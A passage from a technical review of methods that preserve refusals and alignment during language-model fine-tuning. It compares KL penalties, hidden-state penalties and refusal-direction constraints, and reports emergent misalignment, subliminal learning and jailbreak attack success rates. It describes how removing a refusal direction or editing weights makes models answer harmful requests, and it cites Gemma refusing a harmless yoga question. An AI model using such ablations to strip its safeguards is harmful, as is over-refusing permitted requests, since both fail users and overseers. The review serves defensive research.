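| 0.03 | 21.29 / 52.30 | 10.25 / 52.53 |
| 0.1 | 21.67 / 53.27 | 1.58 / 35.77 |
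| 0.3 | 20.42 / 51.33 | 0.00 / 6.60 |
| 1.0 | 20.21 / 51.27 | 0.00 / 0.79 |

As λ rises in the KL column, general misalignment falls and the model eventually learns the task less well, as expected from a penalty. The LDIFS column is flat, and the results on the other three datasets are similar. A penalty strong enough to restrain the hidden states should have slowed learning at some point, even if it did nothing for safety, so LDIFS probably never restrained them.

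The formula in the paper makes this puzzling. It sums the squared differences over every token at the chosen layers, without scaling the vectors first. Each hidden state in Qwen2.5-7B has 3,584 numbers. If every number at five layers shifted by just 0.01, the sum would be about 1.8 per token, or 360 for an example of 200 tokens. With λ = 1, that would be far larger than a task loss of around 1, and training would have stalled. If the code instead averaged over all those numbers, the same shift would add only 0.0001 to the loss and would barely affect training. The results fit an average, or some other very weak version of the penalty, much better than they fit the formula. Measuring the drift in each run would settle the matter, but the results don't include that measurement.

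The λ = 10 that worked for image models is ten times the largest value Kaczér and colleagues tried. However, it multiplied a distance between scaled vectors, so it can't be used to choose a value for a language model.

The choice of inputs could be another reason for the failure. Kaczér and colleagues computed the penalty on the bad advice itself, where the task loss opposes it, rather than on the everyday questions where they wanted the model to stay the same. In *Selective Generalization*, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues tested a whole-state penalty on separate data. They trained Qwen3-8B on harmful medical advice and penalised the mean squared change in every layer's hidden states on about 300 examples of helpful and harmless answers. A KL penalty on the same examples gave a better trade-off between learning the task and staying aligned in general.

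The whole-state penalty did better in Azarbal and colleagues' other experiment. They trained a small Gemma model on problems about greatest common divisors, in which the user sometimes proposed an answer, always a correct one. The model got better at maths but also became sycophantic, confirming wrong answers that it could have corrected. They then applied the penalties to examples in which the assistant corrects a user about capital cities. Both the whole-state penalty and the KL penalty looked promising, though the results varied a lot across six training runs. So a whole-state penalty can have some effect when applied to suitable data, but there is no sign yet that it works better than a penalty on the outputs.

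There is also reason to doubt that a stronger LDIFS penalty would have prevented emergent misalignment. Soligo reports in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* that models fine-tuned on different bad datasets develop the same hidden-state direction for general misalignment. A model can instead learn to misbehave only in the subject it was trained on, but general misalignment gives a lower training loss. A whole-state penalty depends on the size of a change, not its kind. If general misalignment also gives a lower loss for the same amount of movement, training with the penalty would favour it over narrow misalignment. Penalties on a single direction are meant to avoid this by penalising only the movement that matters.

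### What the KL penalty costs

The KL penalty worked. To test what else it prevents a model from learning, Kaczér and colleagues built OpSwap, a task in which the model simplifies arithmetic expressions whose symbols may have changed meaning. In tier 0, the symbols keep their usual meanings. Tier 1 swaps + and ×, so 4 + 2 is 8. Tier 2 also swaps − and ÷, and tier 3 gives all four symbols new meanings in a cycle. Scores are percentages of exactly correct answers.

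| Training | Tier 0 | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.8 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 37.0 | 30.0 | 34.3 | 37.7 |
| LDIFS | 36.0 | 29.4 | 34.9 | 37.7 |
| Selected safety data | 37.1 | 36.1 | 32.5 | 38.5 |
| Persona-vector steering | 36.8 | 34.9 | 31.8 | 39.2 |
| KL penalty | 48.2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

With the KL penalty, the model learned nothing on the altered tiers. With LDIFS, it learned as well as with no defence. Scores this close to ordinary fine-tuning are more evidence that the LDIFS penalty had no effect, so they don't count in its favour.

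It's easy to see why a KL penalty gets in the way here. Under the new rules, the right answer is often a token that the aligned model considers almost impossible. But a weight of 0.1 should not block learning completely. Let $q$ be the probability that the aligned model gives the right token, and $p$ the probability that the fine-tuned model gives it. Treating all the other tokens as one, the loss for this token is

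$$-\ln p + \lambda\left[p \ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}\right]$$

For $q$ = 0.0001 and $\lambda$ = 0.1, the loss is lowest when $p$ is about 0.89, so a model that reached this point would usually get the token right. Perhaps one pass through the data was too short to get there, or the code summed the KL term over tokens but averaged the task loss, which would make the penalty much stronger than 0.1 suggests. Kaczér and colleagues report results on this task for only one penalty weight. On the insecure-code data, a weight of 0.01 cut general misalignment from 4.01% to 1.08% without slowing learning. A weight that small might have let the model learn the new symbols.

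On a more realistic task, the LDIFS penalty did no clear harm. FoQA tests reading comprehension in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers that models rarely see in training. Before fine-tuning, the model got no answers exactly right. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 41.60%, the KL penalty 44.55%, LDIFS 39.45%, selected safety data 40.30% and persona-vector steering 48.80%. When Kaczér and colleagues repeated the experiment five times, ordinary fine-tuning averaged 40.68% and steering 48.91%, so the gain from steering is real, though they can't explain it. The KL and LDIFS scores come from single runs.

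Faroese may be a milder test than it seems. The untrained model's score of exactly zero suggests that it was phrasing its answers differently from the answer key, as well as struggling with the language. Learning to copy a short phrase from the text is a small change in behaviour compared with learning that + means ×.

They also tried reinforcement learning, in which Qwen2.5-3B wrote its own solutions to GSM8K maths problems and another model scored them. This raised accuracy from 66.3% to 90.7%, averaged over three runs. Adding a KL penalty lowered the final accuracy to 87.7% at a weight of 0.1, 78.3% at 0.3, and 61.3%, less than before training, at 1.0. Persona-vector steering, at the strength used in the other experiments, lowered it further, to 38.3%. Accuracy with random safety data was 91.3%, so the data did not lower it.

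### Safety data or a KL penalty

Kaczér and colleagues conclude that mixing in selected safety data is the best defence. In the 7B model, this cut general misalignment by an average of 94.3%, and the model learned its task as well as before. Steering reduced misalignment slightly more, by 96.6%, but it often interfered with the task and failed badly in reinforcement learning.

To select safety data, Kaczér and colleagues first train a few misaligned models on other bad datasets. They then look for safe answers to which the aligned model assigns much higher probability than the misaligned models do, and remove any refusals. For the insecure-code experiment, for instance, they chose examples using models trained on bad legal, medical and security advice, so the method doesn't depend on knowing the user's data in advance. Random safety data sometimes made the model's answers less coherent, and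 selecting the data solved this problem. After training on security advice, 26% of general answers were incoherent with random safety data, 19% with no defence and 15% with selected data.

The case for selection is weaker in Qwen2.5-32B, which they tested without LDIFS. After training on medical advice, general misalignment was 35.42% with no defence, 11.33% with random safety data, 7.89% with selected data and 2.50% with the KL penalty. On legal advice, random data did slightly better than selected data (3.21% against 4.01%), and data selected without removing the refusals did much worse, at 13.77%. Raising the share of selected data from 5% to 50% reduced general misalignment to below half a percent on all four datasets, but training on half as much data again takes correspondingly longer.

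Other researchers prefer the KL penalty. Soligo (2025) reports that mixing bad medical advice with good advice on other subjects did not keep the misalignment narrow, but a KL penalty on other subjects did. Azarbal and colleagues also found that mixing in their roughly 300 examples failed and made the model slightly less aligned in general, while a KL penalty on the same examples helped.

The amount of safety data doesn't explain the disagreement, because 5% of 5,400 examples is 270. The kind of data might, since Azarbal and colleagues got better results from a more varied set. They also used a stricter test, counting an answer as aligned only if it scored at least 80 out of 100, whereas Kaczér and colleagues counted an answer as misaligned only if it scored below 30. A defence that raised scores from below 30 to between 30 and 80 would therefore look successful only by Kaczér and colleagues'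 measure.

The penalties also differ in the data they use. Kaczér and colleagues applied theirs to the user's training data, where it directly opposes what the user wants the model to learn. Soligo and Azarbal, with their respective colleagues, applied it to separate data, which should leave a model much freer to learn that + means ×. Designs that use anchor prompts rest on the same idea, but constrain hidden states instead of probabilities. Azarbal and colleagues still found a trade-off between alignment and learning, and Kaczér and colleagues point to earlier evidence that the protection is fragile. In that earlier work, a little more training without the penalty made a narrowly misaligned model generally misaligned.

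### Penalising only the safety-related tokens

Another way to reduce the drawbacks of a KL penalty is to apply it only to the tokens that a model uses to refuse. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) do this in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* with a method called PACT. To find the tokens, they had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct respond to harmful questions and compared its token probabilities at each position with those of the base model, which has had no safety training. They kept the 50 tokens whose probability had risen most on average. These include "I", "cannot" and "Such", but also "or" and the comma.

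These tokens do influence refusals. Adding 5 to the scores of all 50 tokens in the base model reduced its attack success rate on harmful prompts from 33.5% to 0.5%. The same boost to 50 random tokens left the rate at 35.0%. However, adding 5 to a token's score multiplies its odds by about 148, so this was a very large boost.

PACT weights each of the 50 tokens by $d(v)$, its average rise in probability, and rescales the weighted probabilities so that they add up to 1:

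$$p_{\text{ref}}(v) = \frac{p_{\text{aligned}}(v)\, d(v)}{\sum_{u} p_{\text{aligned}}(u)\, d(u)}$$

The KL penalty then compares the fine-tuned model with this target at each position of the answer.

Harmful training examples create a problem for any penalty of this kind. The penalty's target comes from running the frozen model on the example up to the current token. If the example is a harmful answer that has already begun to comply, the frozen model becomes less likely to refuse, so the target itself is unsafe. PACT therefore mixes in a second set of scores, which the frozen model produces from the answer without the prompt. The formula always gives these scores between 27% and 73% of the mix at the start of the answer, and their share fades later on.

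One experiment tested PACT by adding its parts one at a time. The task was to sort news articles by topic, and 10% of the training data was harmful.

| Penalty | Accuracy (%) | Attack success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.90 | 95.0 |
| KL on all tokens | 89.30 | 73.0 |
| KL on 50 safety tokens | 88.50 | 69.0 |
| With weights | 89.20 | 51.5 |
| With the no-prompt scores | 88.70 | 10.5 |
| With fading | 89.10 | 13.5 |

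Narrowing the penalty to 50 tokens reduced the attack success rate by only 4 points, while using the no-prompt scores reduced it by 41. The no-prompt correction could presumably be added to an ordinary KL penalty too. The ordinary KL penalty was no less accurate than PACT on this task, so there was hardly any accuracy loss for the narrowing to remove. A task like OpSwap, where the ordinary penalty fails, would be a fairer test of the narrowing.

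PACT still defends well against harmful data. When Qwen2.5-7B was fine-tuned on maths with 10% harmful data, PACT cut the attack success rate from 94.5% to 29.5% and lowered accuracy by less than a point. In Llama-3.1-8B the rate fell from 87% to zero. PACT is less useful when the data is harmless. When the news articles contained no harmful examples, ordinary fine-tuning left the attack success rate at 8.0%, while PACT brought it to 6.0% and lowered accuracy by 2.3 points.

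Bach and Tran (2026), in *Guardrails in Logit Space*, propose a simpler method called safety token regularisation. It uses just three words, "I", "cannot" and "can't", and penalises the squared change in their scores before the softmax. As long as fine-tuning leaves alone the output vectors $w_k$ that turn the final hidden state into scores, as LoRA usually does, the penalty at each position is

$$\lambda \sum_k \big(w_k^\top h_\theta - w_k^\top h_{\text{aligned}}\big)^2 = \lambda \sum_k \big(w_k^\top \Delta h\big)^2$$

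Bach and Tran describe it as a constraint on outputs, but it also penalises drift in the final hidden state along up to three directions, while leaving the state free to change in the thousands of others.

After ordinary LoRA training at rank 32 for one pass through the harmless Alpaca data, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful responses to 31.7% of harmful prompts. Holding the score of "I" alone reduced this to 0.0%, and holding "cannot" reduced it to 0.6%. Training Llama-3-8B on 100 harmful examples for 30 passes raised its harmful response rate from 12.7% to 47.3%. With "I" held, the rate rose only to 13.5%, and with both "I" and "cannot" held, it fell to 4.0%. The penalty raised the loss on held-out task data only slightly, from 0.79 without it to 0.80 at a weight of 1 and 0.81 at a weight of 2. It also made each training step take about a third longer.

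Bach and Tran used larger penalty weights for high-risk datasets than for harmless ones, which a provider can't do without knowing what a user has uploaded. Even in principle, a fixed score for "I" does not guarantee a refusal, because fine-tuning can still raise the score of "Sure" above it.

It is also unclear why the method works, since holding the scores of randomly chosen tokens made the model safer too. Bach and Tran suggest that keeping any token-level information from the original model may help to preserve its behaviour. The output vectors of different tokens may also overlap, so that holding one token's score partly holds the scores of others. Either way, the choice of refusal words may matter less than constraining the final hidden state in some way.

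## Holding hidden states along a single refusal direction

Penalising movement only along the refusal direction lets the hidden state change in its thousands of other dimensions. This should interfere less with the task than penalising movement of the whole state, provided researchers can find the direction and it still represents refusal after training has changed the model.

### Finding the direction

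The standard method comes from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, who studied 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. They recorded the hidden states at the few formatting tokens that follow an instruction, where the model has processed the whole request but hasn't begun its answer. For each layer $\ell$ and token position $i$, they averaged the states in each group and subtracted:

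$$r_i^{(\ell)} = \mu_i^{(\ell)} - \nu_i^{(\ell)}$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean for harmful instructions and $\nu$ is the mean for harmless ones. The method is called difference in means because it subtracts one from the other, which cancels out whatever the two groups have in common, such as being instructions in English.

A model with 32 layers and five such tokens yields 160 candidate directions. Arditi and colleagues tried each one on separate prompts in two ways. To add the direction, they replaced every token's hidden state $h$ at that layer with $h + r$. To remove it, they scaled $r$ to length 1, written $\hat r$, and took away the matching component at every layer:

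$$h' = h - \hat r\,\hat r^\top h$$

They kept the candidate direction that best caused refusals when added and prevented them when removed, without otherwise changing the model much. On new prompts, removing the direction made the models answer harmful requests they had refused, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Gemma 7B, for example, refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

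Editing the weights so that no layer can write along $\hat r$ has the same effect as removing $\hat r$ from the hidden states. On 159 harmful requests, this edit raised the attack success rate of Qwen 7B from 7.0% to 79.2%. For Llama-2 7B, the rate reached 79.9% without a system prompt but only 22.6% with the default one, so refusal in that model doesn't depend on this direction alone. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) finds distinct directions for 11 kinds of refusal.

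These experiments are good evidence that the direction influences refusal in a model as released. They do not establish whether ordinary fine-tuning weakens refusals through the same mechanism.

### ProCon

Du and colleagues looked for that route by tracking the refusal direction during training. They fine-tuned LLaMA2-7B, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen2-7B with LoRA on 6,659 reasoning problems and 10,000 everyday dialogues for ten epochs (passes through the data). At several checkpoints, they extracted the direction again at every layer and computed its cosine similarity with the original. The direction rotated away in all three models, most sharply in the first epoch. The rotation grew with depth in the two LLaMA models and was largest in the middle layers of Qwen2.

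Their defence, ProCon (short for projection constraint), penalises changes in the projections of the training answers. For each answer token $s_j$ and each layer, it compares the hidden state's projection onto the original direction with the aligned model's:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_s\left[\sum_{\ell}\sum_{j} \left|\hat r_\ell^\top h_{\theta,\ell}(s_j) - \hat r_\ell^\top h_{\text{aligned},\ell}(s_j)\right|\right]$$

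Because the formula uses the absolute difference rather than its square, the penalty's gradient with respect to a projection has the same magnitude whether the projection has moved a little or a lot.

The penalty reduced the rotation of the refusal direction, especially in the deeper layers, though it isn't obvious that it should. It acts on the user's data, which may contain no harmful requests, and it fixes only one component of each hidden state. Even if it held every projection perfectly, including on harmful prompts, the states for harmful and harmless prompts could still move apart in another dimension, which would rotate the difference between their means.

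A light penalty throughout training ($\lambda$ of 0.1 or 0.2) gave limited protection, and a strong one throughout made the model worse at its task. Du and colleagues therefore apply a strong penalty ($\lambda$ of 1 or 2) only in an early phase, then run the usual ten epochs with no penalty. They argue that the task loss is highest at the start, so the weights change most then. The early phase lasts about four epochs for the Llama models and sixteen for Qwen2, which brings Qwen2's total to 26. The extra training alone doesn't explain the benefit, since ordinary fine-tuning for just as long made the models less safe. Keeping a very light penalty after the early phase changed the attack success rate by about three points at most, and sometimes raised it.

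Finally, the method mixes 1,000 safety examples into the training data. Du and colleagues reason that harmless data sits mostly on one side of the refusal direction, and that examples from the other side strengthen the constraint. But the ordinary task loss on safety examples also teaches a model to refuse, even without the penalty.

### The penalty and the added examples

The table separates the two as far as the experiments allow. Each cell gives the attack success rate, then accuracy on 500 reasoning problems, both in percent. The attacks include plain harmful requests and four kinds of jailbreak, which are prompts written to bypass refusals. For the attack data, Du and colleagues added 100 harmful instructions, paired with compliant answers, to the training set.

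| Training | LLaMA2 | LLaMA2, attack data | LLaMA3 | Qwen2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 6.1 / 41.6 | 6.1 / 41.6 | 5.7 / 73.6 | 18.9 / 63.4 |
| No defence | 61.2 / 66.0 | 67.1 / 66.6 | 71.3 / 76.6 | 69.1 / 75.0 |
| Light penalty throughout | 28.8 / 66.2 | 56.0 / 65.6 | 62.7 / 76.4 | 36.3 / 74.8 |
| Strong early penalty | 20.5 / 66.4 | 39.8 / 66.8 | 37.9 / 77.0 | 33.5 / 75.6 |
| Safety examples only | 35.3 / 66.8 | 46.4 / 65.0 | – | – |
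| Light penalty + examples | 17.0 / 66.8 | 21.6 / 66.4 | 12.5 / 76.8 | 21.2 / 75.8 |
| Strong early penalty + examples | 12.9 / 67.0 | 15.2 / 66.6 | 9.2 / 76.2 | 17.6 / 76.0 |

In LLaMA2, the penalty clearly protects against attacks in a way that the examples don't. On harmless data, the strong early penalty alone lowered the attack success rate by 40.7 points, and the examples alone lowered it by 25.9. Adding the penalty to the examples lowered the rate by a further 22.4 points, compared with only 7.6 when the examples were added to the penalty. With attack data, the two together lowered the rate by 51.9 points, slightly more than the sum of their separate effects.

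The examples may matter more in LLaMA3, where adding them to the strong penalty removed another 28.7 points. No run used the examples alone, but results from another defence, SWAT, provide indirect evidence. SWAT first trains the parts of the model whose changes do least harm to safety. On LLaMA3 it reached 31.4% without the examples, better than ProCon, and 11.0% with them. With the same 1,000 examples, these two quite different methods scored within two points of each other, so the examples probably account for much of the result.

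Some of the apparent gain may also come from the examples teaching the model to use stock refusal phrases more often, without making its answers less harmful. The attack success rate here counts any answer without such a phrase as a successful attack. Du and colleagues also had GPT-4o rate the harm in each answer from 1 to 5. For LLaMA2 on harmless data, adding the examples to the strong penalty lowered the attack success rate from 20.5% to 12.9%, but the average harm rating went from 1.39 to 1.44.

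Encouragingly, no version of ProCon in the table lost more than a point of accuracy compared with ordinary fine-tuning. LLaMA3 is a weak test of this, because ordinary fine-tuning raised its accuracy by only three points.

Du and colleagues also compared penalising every layer with penalising only the last. With the light penalty, LLaMA2's attack success rate was 28.8% for all layers and 48.3% for the last layer, and the other two models showed the same pattern. They conclude that the refusal direction forms gradually across the layers. But the loss sums over layers, so at the same $\lambda$ the all-layer version is also a much stronger penalty. A better comparison would raise $\lambda$ for the single layer until both versions restrained training equally. They also didn't test a penalty along a random direction, which would help separate the effect of protecting refusal from that of restraining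 the model in general.

### The Safety-Direction Penalty

Zhu and colleagues designed the Safety-Direction Penalty (August 2026) to counter harm that arises from training on reasoning data. They trained Qwen2.5-3B and 7B on harmless examples of maths, code and general reasoning, in which each answer begins with a long passage of text marked as thinking. Both models then fulfilled about twice as many of 300 harmful requests as before.

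To explain this, Zhu and colleagues compared their safety direction, which separates refusing from complying, with a reasoning direction, which separates correct solutions from incorrect ones. In the middle and late layers the two directions are somewhat opposed, with corrected cosines down to −0.23 in the 3B model and −0.75 in the 7B model. The researchers infer that better reasoning pushes the model towards compliance. However, the safety direction may be narrower than its name suggests, because all 520 refusals used to compute it have the same wording and the method takes the hidden state at the final token. The correct solutions also came from answer keys and the incorrect ones from the model, so the reasoning direction may partly separate other people's writing from the model's own.

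The penalty is the squared movement along the safety direction $\hat S_\ell$, averaged over a chosen set of layers $M$:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{\ell \in M}\left(\hat S_\ell^\top \Delta h_\ell\right)^2$$

Unlike ProCon, the penalty needs no safety examples in training. Averaging over layers keeps its strength comparable as the number of layers changes. The main experiments use $\lambda = 0.5$.

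Zhu and colleagues choose the layers using the ratio of CKA drift on harmful prompts to CKA drift on harmless ones, measured after one training run without the penalty. They start with the consecutive layers where the ratio peaks, which are layers 20 to 26 of the 3B model and 15 to 19 of the 7B model. If the model remains unsafe after training with the penalty, and its hidden states still move in other layers, they add neighbouring layers with a ratio above 1.

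The 7B model recovered with the initial set. The 3B model barely did, and its hidden states kept moving in later layers, so Zhu and colleagues extended its penalty to layers 19 to 32. The final results were:

| Measure (%) | 3B before | 3B fine-tuned | 3B with penalty | 7B before | 7B fine-tuned | 7B with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests fulfilled | 10.0 | 20.3 | 10.0 | 13.3 | 25.3 | 11.3 |
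| Safety knowledge (multiple choice) | 69.1 | 57.9 | 69.6 | 79.5 | 76.5 | 79.4 |
| Graduate-level science | 29.7 | 28.6 | 25.9 | 33.3 | 35.7 | 31.3 |
| Competition maths, 2024 | 4.2 | 5.8 | 3.8 | 10.4 | 10.8 | 15.0 |
| Competition maths, 2025 | 0.4 | 4.2 | 2.5 | 10.4 | 7.5 | 9.6 |

Both models returned to about their original level of safety. It is hard to judge whether they kept what they had learned, because the fine-tuning had hardly improved their reasoning. With the penalty, both did worse at science than before fine-tuning. The safety result is also not fully independent, because the 300 harmful requests used for the final score had also been used to choose the layers.

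The penalty made the 7B model safer mainly by making it think less often, which weakens the result further. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model used a thinking passage in 60% of its answers to harmful requests. Of those answers, 39% were harmful, compared with 4.2% of the answers without a thinking passage. With the penalty, the model used a thinking passage in only 18% of its answers, but 42% of those were harmful.

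The 3B model, by contrast, used thinking every time. Only 10% of its 300 answers counted as harmful, but 181 got stuck in repetitive loops. All 181 counted as refusals, although the loops in 56 of them included some harmful content. Counting those 56 as harmful would raise the rate from 10.0% to 28.7%, though a stricter count might also raise the undefended model's rate.

The choice of layers also had effects that are hard to reconcile with the theory. When Zhu and colleagues extended the 7B penalty to layers 15 to 23, the share of harmful requests fulfilled rose from 11.3% to 19.3%, even though average movement in the last three layers more than halved. They attribute the rise to increased movement in layer 24, the first layer without a penalty. In the 3B model, penalising only layers 20 and 21 left more movement than penalising layers 20 to 26, but the model fulfilled fewer harmful requests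 (14.3% against 18.7%). Each result comes from a single training run, so noise may explain some of the differences. Across six penalty weights, the 3B model's rate varied between 7.7% and 18.0% with no steady trend.

The problem the penalty addresses may not be common either. Training on the same source of reasoning data did not make Gemma 3 4B, Ministral 3 3B or Qwen2.5-14B fulfil more harmful requests, so the evidence for the defence comes from two models of one family.

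### Leaving a band of movement free

ProCon and the Safety-Direction Penalty both penalise any movement along their direction, however small. In *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (September 2026), Liu, Dong and colleagues propose corridor regularisation, which penalises only movement outside a set band. They tested it on a different problem and measured drift differently, so it is related to the refusal penalties but not a direct competitor.

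In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from data that seems unrelated to the trait. Researchers use a system prompt to make a teacher model love owls or be malicious, then have it write sequences of numbers. A student model fine-tuned on these sequences tends to show the same trait, even after the researchers have filtered out any visible sign of it.

Liu and colleagues track the trait through the probabilities of a fixed set of answers, some typical of the trait and some neutral. Before training, they score these answers under system prompts that do and don't call for the trait, and derive a vector of weights $w$ that captures the difference. If $\ell_\theta$ is the list of the answers' average log-probabilities per token, the student's drift along the trait is

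$$c(\theta) = w^\top(\ell_\theta - \ell_{\theta_0})$$

where $\theta_0$ stands for the weights before training. The loss is then

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\left[\max(0,\, c - \tau)^2 + \max(0,\, -\tau - c)^2\right]$$

With $\tau = 0.1$, for example, a drift of 0.08 adds no penalty and a drift of 0.3 adds $0.04\lambda$. Liu and colleagues set $\tau$ from the variation between test questions in the original model and update the measurement every five training steps.

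They compared this with a KL penalty at five weights, using Qwen2.5-7B and a malicious teacher. "Misaligned answers" is the share of valid answers to eight open-ended questions that a judge model marked as misaligned, and "task accuracy" is accuracy on the number sequences. The figures are averages over three training runs, with standard deviations for the misaligned answers.

| Training | Misaligned answers (%) | Task accuracy (%) |
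|---|---|---|
| No defence | 29.55 ± 2.44 | 99.87 |
| Corridor | 6.45 ± 5.25 | 99.88 |
| KL, λ = 0.5 | 26.29 ± 1.08 | 99.16 |
| KL, λ = 1.0 | 20.06 ± 3.75 | 96.36 |
| KL, λ = 1.5 | 13.58 ± 3.89 | 93.38 |
| KL, λ = 2.0 | 9.87 ± 5.24 | 91.11 |
| KL, λ = 5.0 | 3.57 ± 3.19 | 87.55 |

A strong enough KL penalty protects safety about as well as the corridor, so comparing the corridor only with the weakest penalty would make the difference in safety look much larger than it is. But the strong penalty lowers accuracy by roughly 9 to 12 points, while the corridor causes no such drop here. The test also favours the corridor, because Liu and colleagues built it from prompts that describe the trait they wanted to block, and a KL penalty needs no such knowledge. A provider who doesn't know what a dataset might teach would have to guess which traits to track.

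The band itself seems to contribute little. In the owl experiment, the student named owls in 15.4% of its answers after ordinary fine-tuning. The corridor reduced this to 2.0% and a plain squared penalty on the same measurement to 2.1%, with nearly identical task accuracy. Changing the width of the band also made almost no difference.

Liu and colleagues tested other directions. Penalising a random direction at right angles to the owl direction left the rate at 13.0%, so restraining the student along just any direction isn't enough. But when they built the direction from the same prompts with the animal labels shuffled, the rate fell to 2.5%, almost as low as with the correct labels. This suggests that a penalty can work even if researchers haven't identified the right direction very precisely, so its success is a poor test of whether they understand the mechanism.

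In Llama-3.1-8B, the corridor lowered task accuracy by 3.5 to 4.3 points in the animal experiments, mostly for traits that the student had barely picked up anyway. None of the experiments measured refusals of harmful requests. The same band could also be applied to a hidden state's projection onto the refusal direction, but the owl results give little reason to expect it to work better than a squared penalty.

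### When the direction itself moves

All these penalties measure movement along a direction fixed before training. Suppose refusal initially depends on the direction (1, 0), and fine-tuning changes the later layers so that refusal depends on (0.8, 0.6). If a harmful prompt's hidden state moves from (3, 4) to (3, −1), its projection onto the old direction stays at 3 and the penalty stays at zero. Its projection onto the new direction falls from 4.8 to 1.8, and the model may stop refusing. *RefusalGuard* therefore treats hidden states leaving the refusal region and changes to the region itself as separate failures.

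The rotation that Du and colleagues measured does not prove that this happens. The extracted direction is the difference between two averages, so it also rotates if fine-tuning changes how the model processes harmless prompts, even while refusal still depends on the old direction. Some rotation may also be noise from the choice of prompts. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) extracted directions repeatedly from resampled prompts and found cosines mostly above 0.9, but only 0.7 to 0.8 in the early and middle layers of some Qwen3-8B models. A cosine of 0.9 between two checkpoints may therefore reflect little more than the choice of prompts, unless both extractions used the same ones.

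Heavy training can move the extracted direction a long way. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) reports very low cosine similarities between a base model's refusal direction and those of its instruction-tuned versions. But instruction tuning creates most of a model's refusal behaviour, so this comparison may exaggerate how far a company's later fine-tuning would move the direction.

The most direct test comes from Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*. They took a version of Llama-2-7B-Chat fine-tuned on medical data and tried to repair its refusals by editing the weights, with no further training. The edit strengthens whatever a layer already writes along a direction $r$:

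$$W' = W + \alpha\, r r^\top W$$

They extracted one direction from the aligned model and another from the medical model. The best layer for extraction had also shifted, so they tried each direction at both layers. The table gives attack success rates for GCG, a jailbreak that searches for a string of text to add to the prompt, and for sampling attacks that leave out the usual chat formatting.

| Direction | Layer | GCG (%) | Sampling attacks (%) |
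|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | – | 31 | 18.4 |
| Aligned model's | Medical model's | 4 | 10.8 |
| Aligned model's | Aligned model's | 20 | 11.6 |
| Medical model's | Medical model's | 25 | 16.4 |
| Medical model's | Aligned model's | 27 | 18.6 |

The old direction worked better than the new one at either layer, which favours penalties with a fixed reference. This suggests that the medical model could still use the original direction to refuse, even though difference in means now gave a different one. But for GCG, the old direction worked much better at the new layer, so a penalty confined to the original layer could miss the layer where refusal now happens. The experiment covers one model, and the edit brought no improvement in two milder tests, where the unedited model was already nearly safe.

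Updating the refusal direction during training, instead of keeping it fixed, is hard to do reliably. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025), which trains models to refuse even when part of the refusal direction is missing, tried this and found the updated directions very unstable. They often failed to cause refusals when added or to prevent them when removed, so the final method uses a fixed direction. Extracting a direction also becomes less reliable once refusal is weak. In *COSMIC* (2025), adding a direction found in weakly aligned models lowered attack success by 10 to 20%, but adding more of it had inconsistent effects.

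Updating the reference would also make a drift penalty preserve a damaged state if the model had already lost some of its refusals when the direction was extracted again.

A model can gain a new refusal direction without losing an old one. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a training method that finds a series of refusal directions at different stages. In the final versions of three Llama and Gemma models, four to six of these directions still caused substantial refusal of harmless requests when added one at a time. The method trains models to keep several routes to refusal, so ordinary fine-tuning may leave fewer. If several directions do remain, a penalty on one of them does not protect the others.

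## Protecting a refusal subspace or selected features

Three methods from 2026 protect more than one refusal direction. RefusalGuard and a defence for guard models protect a whole subspace, and CWAC protects 100 features that are active when the model refuses. Their papers report large gains in safety, but some of the published figures contradict each other, so the size of the gains is uncertain.

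### Evidence for several directions

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, found refusal directions by training them. They froze the model and adjusted a candidate direction until adding it made the model refuse harmless requests and removing it made the model answer harmful ones. Another loss term kept removing the direction from changing answers to harmless requests.

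They then searched for whole families of such directions. If $b_1, \dots, b_k$ have length 1 and lie at right angles to each other, their refusal cone is

$$C = \Big\{\sum_{j=1}^{k} \alpha_j b_j : \alpha_j \ge 0\Big\}$$

without the zero vector. For two directions, this is the quarter of the plane between them. The weights can't be negative because moving backwards along a refusal direction weakens refusal. Wollschläger and colleagues sampled 256 directions from each cone and tested what happened when they removed each one. They found working cones of up to five dimensions in Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models. As the cones grew, more of the sampled directions had little effect, especially in small models.

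Two directions at right angles can still affect each other. When Wollschläger and colleagues removed one, the hidden state's component along the other also shrank in later layers, because those layers mix the two. They added a training term to prevent this and still found several independent directions, each weaker than the one before. In Gemma 2 2B, removing four of these together produced more harmful answers than removing the difference-in-means direction. However, they used the difference-in-means direction to generate the target answers for training, so their search may have missed other mechanisms.

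*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* compares directions for different kinds of refusal, including refusals of requests that are incomplete or beyond the model's abilities. Most pairs of directions have a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6. Adding almost any of these directions made models refuse at least 85% of prompts, harmful or not. The direction for incomplete requests had a weaker effect in two of the three models. With it, Llama refused only 65% of harmful prompts and Qwen only 50%. The wording of the refusals depended on the direction, ranging from moral objections to short expressions of confusion.

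Removing the directions gave more varied results. In Gemma-2-9B, removing any single category's direction undid at most 14.1% of refusals, but removing a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 categories undid 81.1%. For Llama-3-8B, the figures were 39.1% and 69.5%. So the choice of prompts may matter as much as the number of directions. The paper also reports that removing the main safety direction made refusals of harmful requests collapse, which is hard to reconcile with its figure of only 1.8% for that direction in Gemma.

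### How RefusalGuard works

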